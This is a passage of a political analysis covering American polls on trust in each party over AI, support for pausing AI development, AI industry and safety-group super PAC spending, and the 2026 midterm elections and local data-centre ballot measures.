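| YouGov, *Party Handling of Issues* | Undated, adult citizens | "Which party do you think does a better job handling…?" | 18% | 20% | About the same 30%, not sure 33% |

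The share of people who named a party ranged from 97% in the Fox poll to 38% in YouGov's, mostly because the polls offered different answers. An NBC News poll that ended in early March also accepted "neither" and "about the same". In that poll, 39% of voters named a party, with 20% choosing Republicans and 19% Democrats. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the 1,000 registered voters surveyed trusted neither party to deal adequately with the problems AI will create.

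A "neither" option seems to have much less effect on which party comes out ahead. Among people who named a party, 53% chose the Democrats in Fox's poll and 52% did in AP-NORC's, even though AP-NORC gave people two ways to avoid choosing. So the option cannot explain why the New York Times/Siena and Quinnipiac results are 15 points apart. Chance would also rarely produce a difference that large in polls of about a thousand people.

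Timing may explain part of the difference. The Times published its poll on 15 September, so most of the interviews probably took place before Trump called the danger a hoax on 14 September. Democrats led in every later poll in the table that has a date. But the pollsters asked different questions, so this is weak evidence that Trump's posts reduced trust in Republicans. Navigator's question also named Trump, who is less popular than his party on some issues. That wording may have helped the Democrats, but it cannot account for their larger lead in Quinnipiac's poll, which asked only about the parties.

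Even the largest Democratic lead on AI, 13 points in Quinnipiac's poll, may have little to do with AI. Voters in that poll preferred a Democratic House by 12 points, so a 13-point lead is about what one would expect if they liked Democrats more in general that month. On health care, the textbook case of issue ownership, Democrats led by 24 points. In the New York Times/Siena poll, they led on the economy, the cost of living, immigration and the deficit, and trailed only on AI. Neither result suggests that voters trust Democrats on AI beyond their general preference for the party. Republicans are no better placed, since only 29% of voters in Quinnipiac's poll preferred them on AI, their lowest share on any of the seven issues.

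Many voters in both parties are unsure that their own party would handle AI better than the other. Only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans told AP-NORC that their party was better equipped to handle it, and roughly three in ten in each party trusted neither, Ortutay and Sanders reported. In July, 51% of adults told Pew Research Center (2026) that they agreed with neither party on AI policy. Navigator found that 44% trusted neither party on AI or did not know, compared with 20% on immigration and 26% on jobs and the economy. Voters have had decades to form a view of the parties on those other issues, but a party that took a clear position on AI might still change people's minds.

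Age divides voters on this question more sharply than sex does. In the New York Times/Siena poll, Republicans led by 15 points among people aged 45 to 64 and trailed by 32 among those under 30. They led by 14 among men and trailed by 6 among women.

Trump's ratings on AI are worse than his party's. AP-NORC found that 31% approved of his handling of AI, and Navigator found 33%. In UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026), 23% thought he had handled AI well and 57% thought poorly, the latter up seven points since March. UMass published those figures on the day of the "hoax" posts, so his ratings had fallen before he wrote them. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) reports an October Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most voters thought the administration was not taking the risks of AI seriously enough. They thought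 the same of Congress, which may be one reason disapproval of Trump has not turned into trust in Democrats.

### Danger, speed and jobs

Similar shares of Democrats and Republicans told AP-NORC that the government should make it a high priority to keep AI under human control. The parties were also close on promoting innovation, but far fewer people in either party considered it as important, so a Republican politician who puts innovation first is not following most Republicans. The parties differed more on the environment, which matters more to Democrats, and on competing with other countries, which matters more to Republicans.

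The table below compares answers from several polls. Some grouped people by party and others by their 2024 vote, so small differences in the partisan gap from poll to poll mean little.

| View | Democrats or Harris voters | Republicans or Trump voters | Gap in points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oppose an AI data centre in their community | 76% | 52% | 24 | UMass Poll |
| AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | 22 | AP-NORC |
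| Very or somewhat worried about losing work to AI | 37% | 21% | 16 | Annenberg |
| AI is advanced enough that development should pause | 58% | 44% | 14 | Politico |
| At least a moderate chance that AI destroys humanity | 70% | 60% | 10 | Politico |

The last two rows come from a September Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults, which Landymore (2026) broke down by 2024 vote in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. The 17% who were "almost certain" that AI could wipe everyone out were evenly split between Harris and Trump voters. Only 26% of the public thought AI leaders' warnings were a marketing stunt, so David Sacks's view of the companies' motives is a minority one.

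Fear of extinction therefore does little to explain why so many more Democrats than Republicans think AI is moving too fast. Worry about jobs probably explains more. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), based on interviews in February and March, found that 37% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans worried about losing their job or having their hours cut because of AI. Among people who were working, the figures were roughly 51% and 31%. Democrats also worry more about AI's effect on the environment. Laws that protect workers and the environment could address both worries without halting AI development.

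Opposition to data centres also may not reflect fear of AI. UMass found that even among Trump's strongest supporters, 42% opposed having a data centre nearby and 25% were in favour. But when UMass asked people to explain their answers, 28% mentioned the environment or natural resources, 15% land use and local disruption, and 10% utility bills. Only 13% mentioned distrust of AI or the industry. Jesse Rhodes, one of the poll's directors, warned against treating opposition to data centres as a measure of broader fears about AI.

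Even people who fear AI itself are often thinking of its misuse. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, but the computer scientist Brian O'Neill, commenting on the results, said Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others. The top worry in Navigator's poll was criminals and other bad actors using AI for things like cyberattacks, which concerned 75%. A pause would keep stronger tools from such people, but testing, liability and better policing also address misuse. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

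### Support for a pause or a ban

Politico's poll gives the clearest comparison of how each party's voters view a pause in AI development. Among Harris voters, 58% said AI was now advanced enough that development should pause, while 28% wanted companies to keep building powerful AI because of its potential benefits. Trump voters were more evenly split, with 44% for a pause and 40% for continuing. Overall, 48% of Americans supported a pause.

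More Trump voters wanted to pause AI development than to continue it, even though Trump was promising to press ahead. They agree much more on milder measures. In May, only 13% of them said the government should leave AI to the market, and about three in four wanted strict regulation or broad principles for companies, according to *Poll: Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump’s AI agenda* (2026), which reported an earlier Politico survey. The Republican base would be far more willing to support a candidate who promised rules than one who promised a pause. The 13% is well below the share of Trump voters who wanted to keep building in September, so many who oppose a pause must still want some regulation.

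The word "pause" leaves unclear how long development would stop and whether respondents were thinking of frontier models or the chatbot on their phone. Polls on superintelligence avoid some of that ambiguity. Just before the midterms, over half of voters told the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette that they opposed companies building superintelligent AI, as Mousicos (2026) reported in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*. Of these polls, this one comes closest to measuring support for a ban, although respondents may oppose the work without wanting criminal penalties for it.

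Trump may also have made the term "superintelligence" harder to use in polls. After his meeting with AI executives, he signed an order rebranding AI as "Super Intelligence". Most people had heard little or nothing about this when Navigator asked in early October. If the name catches on, people who oppose "superintelligence" in a future poll may just dislike AI in general.

Support for a slowdown is harder to separate from general unease. The AP-NORC question about speed did not offer a remedy. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports another September poll in which half of voters said AI was moving too fast, but that question did not offer a remedy either. The share of Republicans who call the pace too fast, 54%, is 10 points higher than the share of Trump voters who want a pause. Between Democrats and Harris voters, the gap is 18 points. Some people in both parties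 who think AI is moving too fast but do not want a pause might support a slowdown.

### When the question mentions falling behind

Pollsters can lower support for restraint by mentioning a rival in the question. In Politico's poll, 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but the public was split on whether slowing down to reduce that risk would be acceptable if the United States might fall behind. Goddard (2026) reported in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* that many Americans, especially Trump voters, prioritize keeping the country's lead over China and others.

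That would probably be enough to turn Trump voters against a pause, since the lead for pausing among them would disappear if three in every hundred switched to continuing. Among Harris voters, it would take 15 in every hundred. A Republican who campaigned for a pause would face opponents who kept bringing up China, so the result when the question mentions China is a better guide to that candidate's prospects than the 44%.

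However, the question described the least attractive slowdown, one that costs America its lead. The joint pause that 17 Democratic senators asked Trump to consider would bind China too. A better test would randomly divide a large sample into three groups and ask the first about a pause with no mention of China, the second about a pause that China ignored, and the third about a pause that inspectors could verify in both countries. Comparing the second and third groups would show how many Republicans object to losing the race and how many object to stopping AI at all. A treaty could win over only those who object to losing the race.

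### Are views of AI dividing by party?

Republicans and Democrats felt much the same about AI until recently. Mahoning Matters reported Pew surveys from early in Trump's second term in which 11% of Republicans and 10% of Democrats were more excited than concerned about AI. In the 2024 Axios Harris Poll 100, an annual ranking of companies' reputations, the two parties also had roughly equal views of AI companies. By May 2026, Republicans had grown more positive and Democrats had almost no favourable view of them left, according to The Washington Times (2026). Axios (2026) reported that in the same survey, 44% of Republicans said their opinion of AI had improved over the past year, compared with 35% of Democrats.

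Axios suggested that Trump's enthusiasm may have reassured Republicans. An experiment published in 2019 by the political scientists Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope supports that explanation. They told some Republicans that Trump backed a conservative policy and others that he backed a liberal policy on the same subject, and many moved towards whichever position they had heard was his. If opinions on AI work the same way, Republican support for a pause will stay limited while Trump opposes one, but a later Republican leader who wanted a pause could increase support quickly.

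Navigator's monthly polls show that Republican opinion of AI is unsettled. In December 2025, 55% of Republicans viewed AI favourably and 38% unfavourably, a net score of +17. The score fell to −1 the following September, the month of Jacob Coxon's resignation and Dario Amodei's essay, and was back at +15 in October. A 16-point swing in one month is a little more than chance would normally produce among the few hundred Republicans in a typical national sample. The warnings probably alarmed Republicans, but most of the effect faded within weeks.

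Politico published its result in mid-September, when the alarm was at its height. If Republicans' support for a pause fell as their view of AI recovered, the gap between the parties is now wider than 14 points. Another incident like the Hugging Face breach might alarm Republicans again, but their leaders would have only a few weeks to turn that alarm into support for a law.

Besides Trump, Elon Musk might influence Republican voters if he campaigned for a slowdown. He has endorsed Amodei's call to slow down, and although he is unpopular with the public as a whole, his net favourability among Republicans was +31 in Navigator's October poll. Amodei has much less reach, since 83% of Americans did not know who he was.

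Republicans are also more likely than Democrats to trust the government to regulate AI. In one of the Pew surveys, 54% of Republicans and people who lean Republican had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36% of Democrats and people who lean Democratic. The gap probably has something to do with who was president, because voters tend to trust the government more when their own party runs it. Democrats might therefore trust the officials enforcing a pause more under a Democratic president.

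### How much better the Democratic base fits

Democratic voters are more likely than Republican voters to support a pause. On the one question that asked directly about it, support was 14 points higher among Harris voters than among Trump voters, and the lead for pausing over continuing was 26 points larger. A Democrat who called for a pause in a presidential primary would start with support from a majority of the party's voters, while a Republican would start with a party almost evenly divided.

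But voters for the same candidate disagree about a pause almost as often as voters for different candidates. The chance that one of two randomly chosen voters supports a pause and the other does not is about 49% if both voted for Harris or both for Trump, and 51% if they voted for different candidates. Knowing how someone voted in 2024 therefore barely helps in guessing whether they want a pause. Trump and Harris won similar numbers of votes, so more than two in five of their voters who want a pause voted for Trump.

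Republicans who want a pause will not necessarily switch to the Democrats over the issue. When Fox News made voters choose between the parties on AI in April, 84% of Republicans preferred their own and 13% preferred the Democrats. Most Republicans who want a pause probably still trust their own party more to handle AI, even though its leaders oppose one. If Democrats made a pause their policy, many of the Republicans who agree with it might still prefer to wait for someone in their own party to propose it.

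## AI money in campaigns and which party it ties down

A politician who campaigned for a pause would need donors as well as voters. In 2026, most of the organised money for and against AI rules went through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give to candidates. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported that they spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, counted $72.3 million, with groups that want stricter rules spending $44.4 million and groups that want lighter ones spending $27.9 million. People who work in AI supplied much of the money on both sides.

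### The main funds

Leading the Future, the largest fund that favors light regulation, wants one national AI law that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. It runs a committee for each party, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans. In February the committees had almost equal reserves, $5.4 million and $5 million, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026). Curi (2026) reported in *AI safety money floods into political races* that the network had supported more than 15 Democrats and more than 25 Republicans.

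The network's ads were tailored to each party's voters. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) reports that Think Big praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA", Trump's movement, while the network promoted Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, as a "MAGA warrior". The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that American Mission spent about $372,000 airing an ad for Gober that never explicitly mentioned AI.

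Leading the Future has raised far more than it has visibly spent on candidates. By April it said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026). *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports election spending of $28.4 million by mid-October. An affiliated nonprofit, which need not disclose its donors, may account for some of the gap. *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the network also routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, and that a watchdog alleges this broke federal disclosure rules.

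Public First is the main network on the other side. It too has a committee for each party, Jobs and Democracy for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans. Its nonprofit, Public First Action, had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (Axios, 2026). Anthropic has given the nonprofit $40 million in all, but *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that the company barred it from spending the money on elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million of his own money.

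Public First Action can still help candidates despite Anthropic's condition. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* describes an advertisement in which the nonprofit said that New Jersey "needs leaders like" Josh Gottheimer and asked people to call him. The advertisement might not count as political activity under tax rules because it didn't tell viewers how to vote. Anthropic's gifts also free up other donors' money for elections, and the nonprofit does not name most of those donors. An early analysis, Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*, traced at least $5.5 million in the network's super PACs to undisclosed donors other than Anthropic.

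Two newer groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, mostly attack politicians they consider too close to the AI industry. By October, Guardrails had raised $11.7 million from donors including AI workers and the teachers' union AFT. Tomorrow Together, whose leaders include a veteran of Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, announced $4 million in spending that month.

Meta concentrated on state elections because states have written most American AI laws. By February it had committed about $65 million to super PACs that support candidates from both parties.

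Elon Musk gave more than any of these funds spent. Shultz (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Billionaire Co-Founder Completes Conservative Rebrand* that Musk gave at least $276 million to help Republicans between July and mid-October. Much of it went to a super PAC supporting Ken Paxton, the party's Senate candidate in Texas. Musk owns a frontier AI company, but he has backed Republicans for many reasons, so his donations are weak evidence of what he wants on AI.

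### Alex Bores in New York

Leading the Future spent about $8.2 million to defeat Alex Bores, more than it spent on any other race and more than a quarter of its total spending by mid-October. Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, sponsored the state's frontier AI law and was running in the Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in Congress. Public First spent about $15 million to support him, according to Stan.

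Bores also had help from individual donors. Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems’ AI problem* found that three quarters of his campaign donations came from outside New York, many of them from wealthy AI safety advocates. Another super PAC supporting him initially had only one donor, an Anthropic employee.

Bores lost in June, finishing second to Micah Lasher. But Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, and has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Leading the Future kept Bores, its main target, out of Congress without getting a representative who agreed with it. Bores told The Intercept that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

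Bores's loss is poor evidence that industry money decides elections, because his supporters outspent his opponents by almost two to one. But the network may have cared more about the effect on other politicians. Molly White, who tracks the industry's political spending, said in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that one junior member of Congress would have little influence on AI law. She thought the super PACs mainly wanted to send "a message to other candidates" who were considering a position on regulation.

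That message was severe, since the law Bores sponsored covers disclosure and testing, the mildest kind of regulation. A candidate who wanted a halt could expect the industry to fight at least as hard. But the threat also provoked opposition. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund, told Curi that he began donating because he feared a "very deep-pocketed and ruthless political entity" would silence politicians. Public First Action raised $20 million in the last ten days of June, around the time of the primary, which its organisers attributed to a backlash against such spending.

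### Scott Wiener in San Francisco

Scott Wiener, a California state senator, wrote SB 1047, the frontier AI bill that Gavin Newsom vetoed, and SB 53, the milder bill that Newsom signed. In 2026 Wiener ran for the San Francisco seat that Nancy Pelosi was leaving, and he won in November. Hashim and Irwin reported that in October Public First gave another $3 million to a super PAC supporting him. Anthropic employees also gave directly to his campaign.

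The seat was almost certain to go to a Democrat, so the money could influence only which Democrat won it. Outside spending is probably most useful in a race like this, where voters cannot choose by party. But Wiener was already a prominent local politician, and he might have won without the extra $3 million.

Wiener's victory also shows the kind of candidate safety donors currently get for their money. He will arrive in Congress with more experience writing frontier AI law than almost anyone there, but even SB 1047, the stricter of his two bills, would have let companies keep training new models.

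### Win records and the Democratic wave

A fund can build an impressive record by backing candidates who were going to win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, did this. Fairshake advertised a success rate of roughly 92%. It won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future followed Fairshake's model and spent most of its roughly $10 million in the general election on safe seats.

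The more informative results are below, as Gage reported them. Leading the Future's row leaves out its safe seats.

| Network | Democrats it supported | Republicans it supported |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Jared Moskowitz (Florida) won | Darline Graham (South Carolina), Aaron Flint (Montana) and Laurie Buckhout (North Carolina) lost |
| Public First | Scott Wiener (California), Manny Rutinel (Colorado), Brian Poindexter (Ohio) and Bob Brooks (Pennsylvania) won | Pete Ricketts (Nebraska) won; Carlos De La Cruz and Alex Mealer (Texas), Rhett Marques (Alabama) and Scott Singer (Florida) lost |

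A candidate's party predicts almost every result in the table, while the network that paid for the ads predicts very little. In Florida, the network that wants light regulation backed Moskowitz, and the one that wants strict regulation backed Singer, his Republican opponent. All ten politicians whom Guardrails and Tomorrow Together targeted in the general election also lost, but most of them were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that of the Democratic wave.

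Leading the Future's money may have hurt Graham, the candidate it supported in South Carolina. Two super PACs linked to the network spent $4.8 million on her, its largest expenditure in a competitive general election, and her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". If AI money makes candidates easier to attack, politicians have less reason to want it or to fear losing it.

### Safety money and a halt

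Campaign money that supports AI regulation does not necessarily support a halt to AI development. Public First wants binding rules for frontier companies. WYSU (2026) quotes Anthropic's description of Public First Action as a group that "opposes federal efforts to freeze state progress without adequate federal safeguards". The group could therefore accept a federal law that overrides state laws if the federal law were strict enough. It and Leading the Future mainly disagree about how strict such a law should be, and a company could train larger models while obeying even Public First's version.

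Public First also supports export controls on AI chips, but Amodei argues for them as part of a plan in which American development continues.

Anthropic has a financial reason to prefer rules to a halt. According to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI are each valued at close to $1 trillion and are preparing to sell shares to the public. A halt would make those shares worth much less. Amodei has said he would accept a pause if it were verifiable and included China, so the company does not oppose every halt. But Anthropic, Public First's biggest donor, does oppose stopping American companies first, which Elissa Slotkin and Bernie Sanders have proposed. It is unclear whether Public First's network would drop a candidate who proposed this, because no prominent case has come up.

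Individual donors may be willing to go further than the companies. Curi counted $48 million from safety groups and individuals by mid-October, including donations from Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, the OpenAI researcher who endorsed the Sanders and Casar ban. In *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's*, Pho and Waldron (2026) found that OpenAI employees tended to donate in line with Anthropic's politics rather than their own executives'. Brockman cancelled a second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future partly because his staff objected.

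Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, which donates to Guardrails Alliance, called for a pause in December. But Gage says the group objects to who controls AI, not to the technology itself. The group wants to make the industry's money "politically toxic". That would indirectly help advocates of a halt, because politicians would have less to lose by angering AI companies.

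### What ties down Republicans

AI companies and their executives gave millions to Trump's inauguration, and Campaign Legal Center argues that they got clear "returns" in influence over policy. The argument is plausible but hard to prove, because before Trump won, the Republican platform had already promised to repeal Biden's AI order. The donors may have rewarded a policy he already favoured.

Republicans in Congress depend more on Musk, whose $276 million was over three times what all the AI super PACs spent on congressional races. In principle this could make the party more flexible, because Musk agreed with Amodei in September that AI development should slow down. A Republican who proposed a joint slowdown might keep Musk's support, but a halt would also stop his own company's work. So far he has paid to elect a party whose leaders reject both a slowdown and a halt.

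Some industry money has nevertheless gone to Republicans who want new rules. Leading the Future spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, who cosponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. Another pro-AI group, Alliance for a Better Future, spent about $1 million on Mike Rogers in Michigan. Rogers wanted a slowdown, and his Democratic opponent wanted to ban superintelligence. Donors who want influence with the majority party have to tolerate some disagreement, which probably gives Republicans room to support testing or emergency powers, but not a halt.

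People at Anthropic have begun giving to Republicans too. Co-founder Tom Brown gave $250,000 to a super PAC for Republican Senate candidates. He also gave $5,300 to Marsha Blackburn's campaign for governor of Tennessee, as Shultz (2026) reported in *Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes*. Blackburn helped defeat the moratorium on state AI laws. These sums are far smaller than Musk's, and Shultz sees them as part of Anthropic's effort to win over the Trump administration.

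### What ties down Democrats

Democrats also have donors in Silicon Valley. The Leading the Future network spent over $1.1 million to help former congresswoman Melissa Bean win a Democratic primary in Illinois, and $1.4 million on Jesse Jackson Jr.'s attempt to return to Congress, according to Common Dreams. But the network's standing among Democratic donors has fallen. Ron Conway, an investor who gives heavily to the party, now regrets donating to the network.

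California's public finances may be a stronger constraint than campaign donations, at least for Newsom. The richest 1% of Californians pay roughly 40% of the state's income tax in a typical year, and much of that comes from gains on technology shares. If OpenAI and Anthropic sell shares to the public, their employees will owe the state a lot of tax. A halt to AI development could remove some of that revenue, and a governor would have to cut spending on schools or health care to make up for it.

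Some other Democrats could support a pause without putting a large donor or a state budget at risk. JB Pritzker is a billionaire who has largely paid for his own campaigns, and Slotkin's state has no frontier AI company to lose. The party's growing ties to safety-minded donors may matter more to them, because these donors make it easy to campaign for audits and reviews but offer no obvious reward for going further.

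### Small donors

A politician with enough small donors can ignore all of these funds. Sanders built two presidential campaigns on small donations, which helps explain why he can call for a ban without worrying about investors. Most candidates are less famous and cannot raise as much from small donors. According to Shultz, a super PAC supporting Paxton raised almost three times as much in one quarter as his opponent James Talarico's campaign and main super PAC combined.

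The typical AI worker who donates to campaigns is wealthy, so these donations are less of a grassroots alternative than they appear. By the end of March, Anthropic employees had made 302 donations worth more than $880,000, an average of over $12,500 per donor, according to Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms*. That implies about 70 donors. Federal law limits each of them to giving any one candidate $3,500 per election, so none of them can dominate a campaign as Musk can. This money is also more useful to candidates than a super PAC's, because they control it and television stations must charge them less for advertisements.

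The Information reported that Sam Liccardo, a Silicon Valley Democrat, has been trying to direct small amounts of technology money to his colleagues. He thinks voters will mind it less than a billionaire's cheque. Some activists want candidates to refuse such money altogether. QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future* campaign, which more than 50 grassroots groups have joined, asks politicians to pledge to reject Leading the Future's support. A pledge can protect a candidate's reputation, but a super PAC can still spend millions against them, as one did against Bores.

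### Massie's charge

In December Amodei wrote that the coming months would be an intense time for AI legislation and that he would push for strong guardrails. Thomas Massie replied to the post by accusing technology executives of writing their own rules and setting up PACs to fund the politicians who pass them. He called this a "doom loop", Newsweek reported.

Anthropic defended its political spending when it announced its first $20 million gift in February, saying it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while politicians wrote AI policy and that "vast resources" had gone to groups opposed to more regulation. If Anthropic stayed out, Leading the Future would face less opposition and Congress would probably pass weaker rules. Leading the Future defends its spending in both parties by pointing out that AI legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate.

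The two networks spent millions against each other over Bores, so Massie is wrong if he means that one industry lobby controls the outcome. He has a better case if he means that the money narrows the policy options. Both networks want rules that let frontier companies keep building, so a member of Congress can find wealthy allies for light or strict regulation, but not easily for a halt. Nick Penniman, who runs the political reform group Issue One, expects AI companies to "play both sides of the aisle" to keep regulation weak (Mills 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

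Massie puts his hope in a future president instead of Congress, but presidents need donors too, and AI companies were quick to give to Trump. A president could avoid depending on them only by raising money elsewhere or not running again.

### Money for 2028

Both networks say they will continue. Leading the Future ended the campaign with just over $20 million and calls its work a "multi-cycle effort". Brad Carson of Public First said, "We showed our might." Sam Altman, whose company's president helped finance Leading the Future, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

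In October, Hashim expected Leading the Future to regroup with a "much more partisan" plan for 2028. He did not name a party, but the group's setbacks with Democratic donors make Republicans the likelier partner. Democrats would then have less industry money to lose by opposing fast AI development, and a Republican who wanted a pause would find it harder to raise money for a presidential primary.

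Anthropic is trying to avoid that kind of partisan divide. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic is launching a 'presidential engagement' effort to advise candidates*, reports that the company wants to brief every serious candidate in both parties on AI and "the case for governing it well". Anthropic's employees may soon have far more to spend on politics than its political staff does. Once they can sell their shares, a few hundred researchers could finance a presidential super PAC by themselves, and some of them want AI development to stop.

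## What the 2026 midterm elections tested

On 3 November 2026 Democrats won both chambers of Congress by wider margins than almost anyone had predicted. A month later they had 260 House seats to the Republicans' 173, their largest majority in over 30 years (Commander, 2026, *Democrats flip House seat, expand largest majority in over 30 years*). Louisiana voters will fill the last two seats in runoffs on 12 December (Skinner, 2026, *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*). Democrats will also have 56 of the 100 Senate seats, counting two senators who caucus with them. Their last Senate gain came in Alaska, which had not elected a Democratic senator since 2008 (Hanson, 2026, *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*).

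Voters had many reasons to punish Republicans. In *The AI backlash needs a plan*, a column in the technology newsletter Platformer, Newton (2026) writes that voters in exit polls complained about high fuel and grocery prices, the conflict with Iran, and corruption in the Trump administration. He thinks anger at AI and at Trump's closeness to technology companies also mattered, but it is hard to tell how much.

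### Forty of 41 contests, and 1% of voters

On the same day, voters decided 41 local measures affecting data centres, and the side opposing development won 40. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers, Mills reported. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposal to require a review of data centres and other developments.

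Yet when Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, asked people what had driven their vote, AI came last, at 1%. The two results are compatible because voters decide on a data centre separately in a ballot measure, but weigh many issues together when they vote for Congress. Someone could vote against a data centre and then choose a senator because of grocery prices.

Polls taken before the election support Buchanan. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a New York Times/Siena poll in which fewer than 0.5% of voters named AI or data centres as the most important issue in their vote, while 22% named the economy. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 3% called AI the country's most important problem.

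*AISN #85*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, reports a poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). This need not contradict the other polls, because a person can call many things a major factor, and even more people said so of corruption, the cost of living and the Iran war. The 56% shows that AI was on many voters' minds, but the 1% is a better guide to how many would abandon their party over it.

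A small group of voters can still decide a close race. Hashim and colleagues point out that gun safety and abortion have never been top-five issues for most voters, but each has enough single-issue voters to swing elections. In Minnesota's 1st district, the Democrat Jake Johnson won by 317 votes out of about 326,000. If 1% of those voters had voted on AI alone, and three quarters of them had chosen Johnson, that group would have given him about 1,600 more votes than his opponent, five times his margin. Almost any minor issue could have decided a race that close, but few races were. Democrats won the national House vote by about 14 points.

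### What a vote against a data centre asks for

The local measures varied a lot. Voters in Edgewater, Florida, put a ban on data centres in the city's charter, while those in Perry, Ohio, set financial and operating conditions for large data-centre companies that want tax breaks. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes a report on both by the news site Semafor.

Most objections to a data centre concern local matters such as power bills, water, land and noise, and a company can remove most of them by building elsewhere. If it gives up a site in Edgewater and builds in another state, the people of Edgewater get everything they voted for, but the company can still train its next model, so people who fear superintelligence are no safer.

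Newton expects AI companies to respond by moving data centres to other states, other countries or even into space. After the results came in, Elon Musk wrote that data centres in space were "looking pretty appealing right now" (Hashim, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Transformer, 2026).

Some objections to data centres would remain even if they were built elsewhere. In Buchanan's focus groups, people described them as "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works", and some wondered whether they would be used for surveillance. When he explained that data centres run services like Netflix and satellite navigation, they replied that those already worked well and asked why anyone needed more. This objection is closer to a demand for a halt, because it is about whether further growth is needed. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, thinks wider anxieties about AI affected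 how people saw the buildings. But the ballot measures did not cover those anxieties, so the results do not measure how many people shared them.

Enough local bans could slow frontier AI, whatever the voters' motives. Hashim reported that, the day after the election, Goldman Sachs warned investors that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data-centre capacity. Frontier development would probably slow by less, because companies would keep their existing data centres and could reserve them for their most important training runs. *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* (Revell, 2026) reports that analysts also expected spending on AI to stay strong in 2027.

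Persily also looked at which places had voted to restrict data centres. "You don't see much of a difference between Democrats and Republicans," he said, at least in how they voted. This is surprising because the UMass poll found Democrats 24 points more likely than Republicans to oppose an AI data centre in their community. One explanation is that data centres tend to reach the ballot where a project has already angered residents of both parties. The 41 places are therefore a poor sample of the country. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, warned against treating their votes as a national mandate, because other places want the investment.

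The local results have already moved one prominent Republican. On 11 November Josh Hawley became the "highest-ranking Republican to back a nationwide moratorium" on data centres, according to Politico (quoted in Mathis 2026, *Is AI on defense after the midterms?*). Unlike Edgewater's ban, a national moratorium would probably slow frontier AI, because companies could not escape it by moving to another state. Hawley now supports the central demand of Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez's bill, which most Democrats considering a run for president have avoided endorsing. If he keeps making the case, Democrats may have to compete with him for voters who oppose data centres.

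### Texas, Ohio and Michigan

Gina Hinojosa unseated Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, after campaigning for an immediate moratorium on new data centres. Few winners promised anything as drastic, and Texas is one of the main places where AI companies are building. She would probably need the state legislature's help to make the moratorium last.

*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats win. Hinojosa's victory is weak evidence for this, because Democrats also won the Senate race in Texas that day, and she could have won on the same swing to the party. Mamo noted that Abbott had also grown more sceptical of data centres as the election approached. Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, had done the same and won another term, so the two men's results differed by party even though both had moved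 in the same direction on data centres.

In Ohio, Sherrod Brown beat Senator Jon Husted, whom he called "the face of data centers". As lieutenant governor, Husted had recruited data-centre companies to the state and given them tax breaks. Brown was attacking favours to a rich industry, a complaint that legislators could address by ending the tax breaks. Amy Acton, the Democrat who won the governorship, had promised to restrict data-centre development. Neither Brown's attack nor Acton's promise concerned which AI models companies may train.

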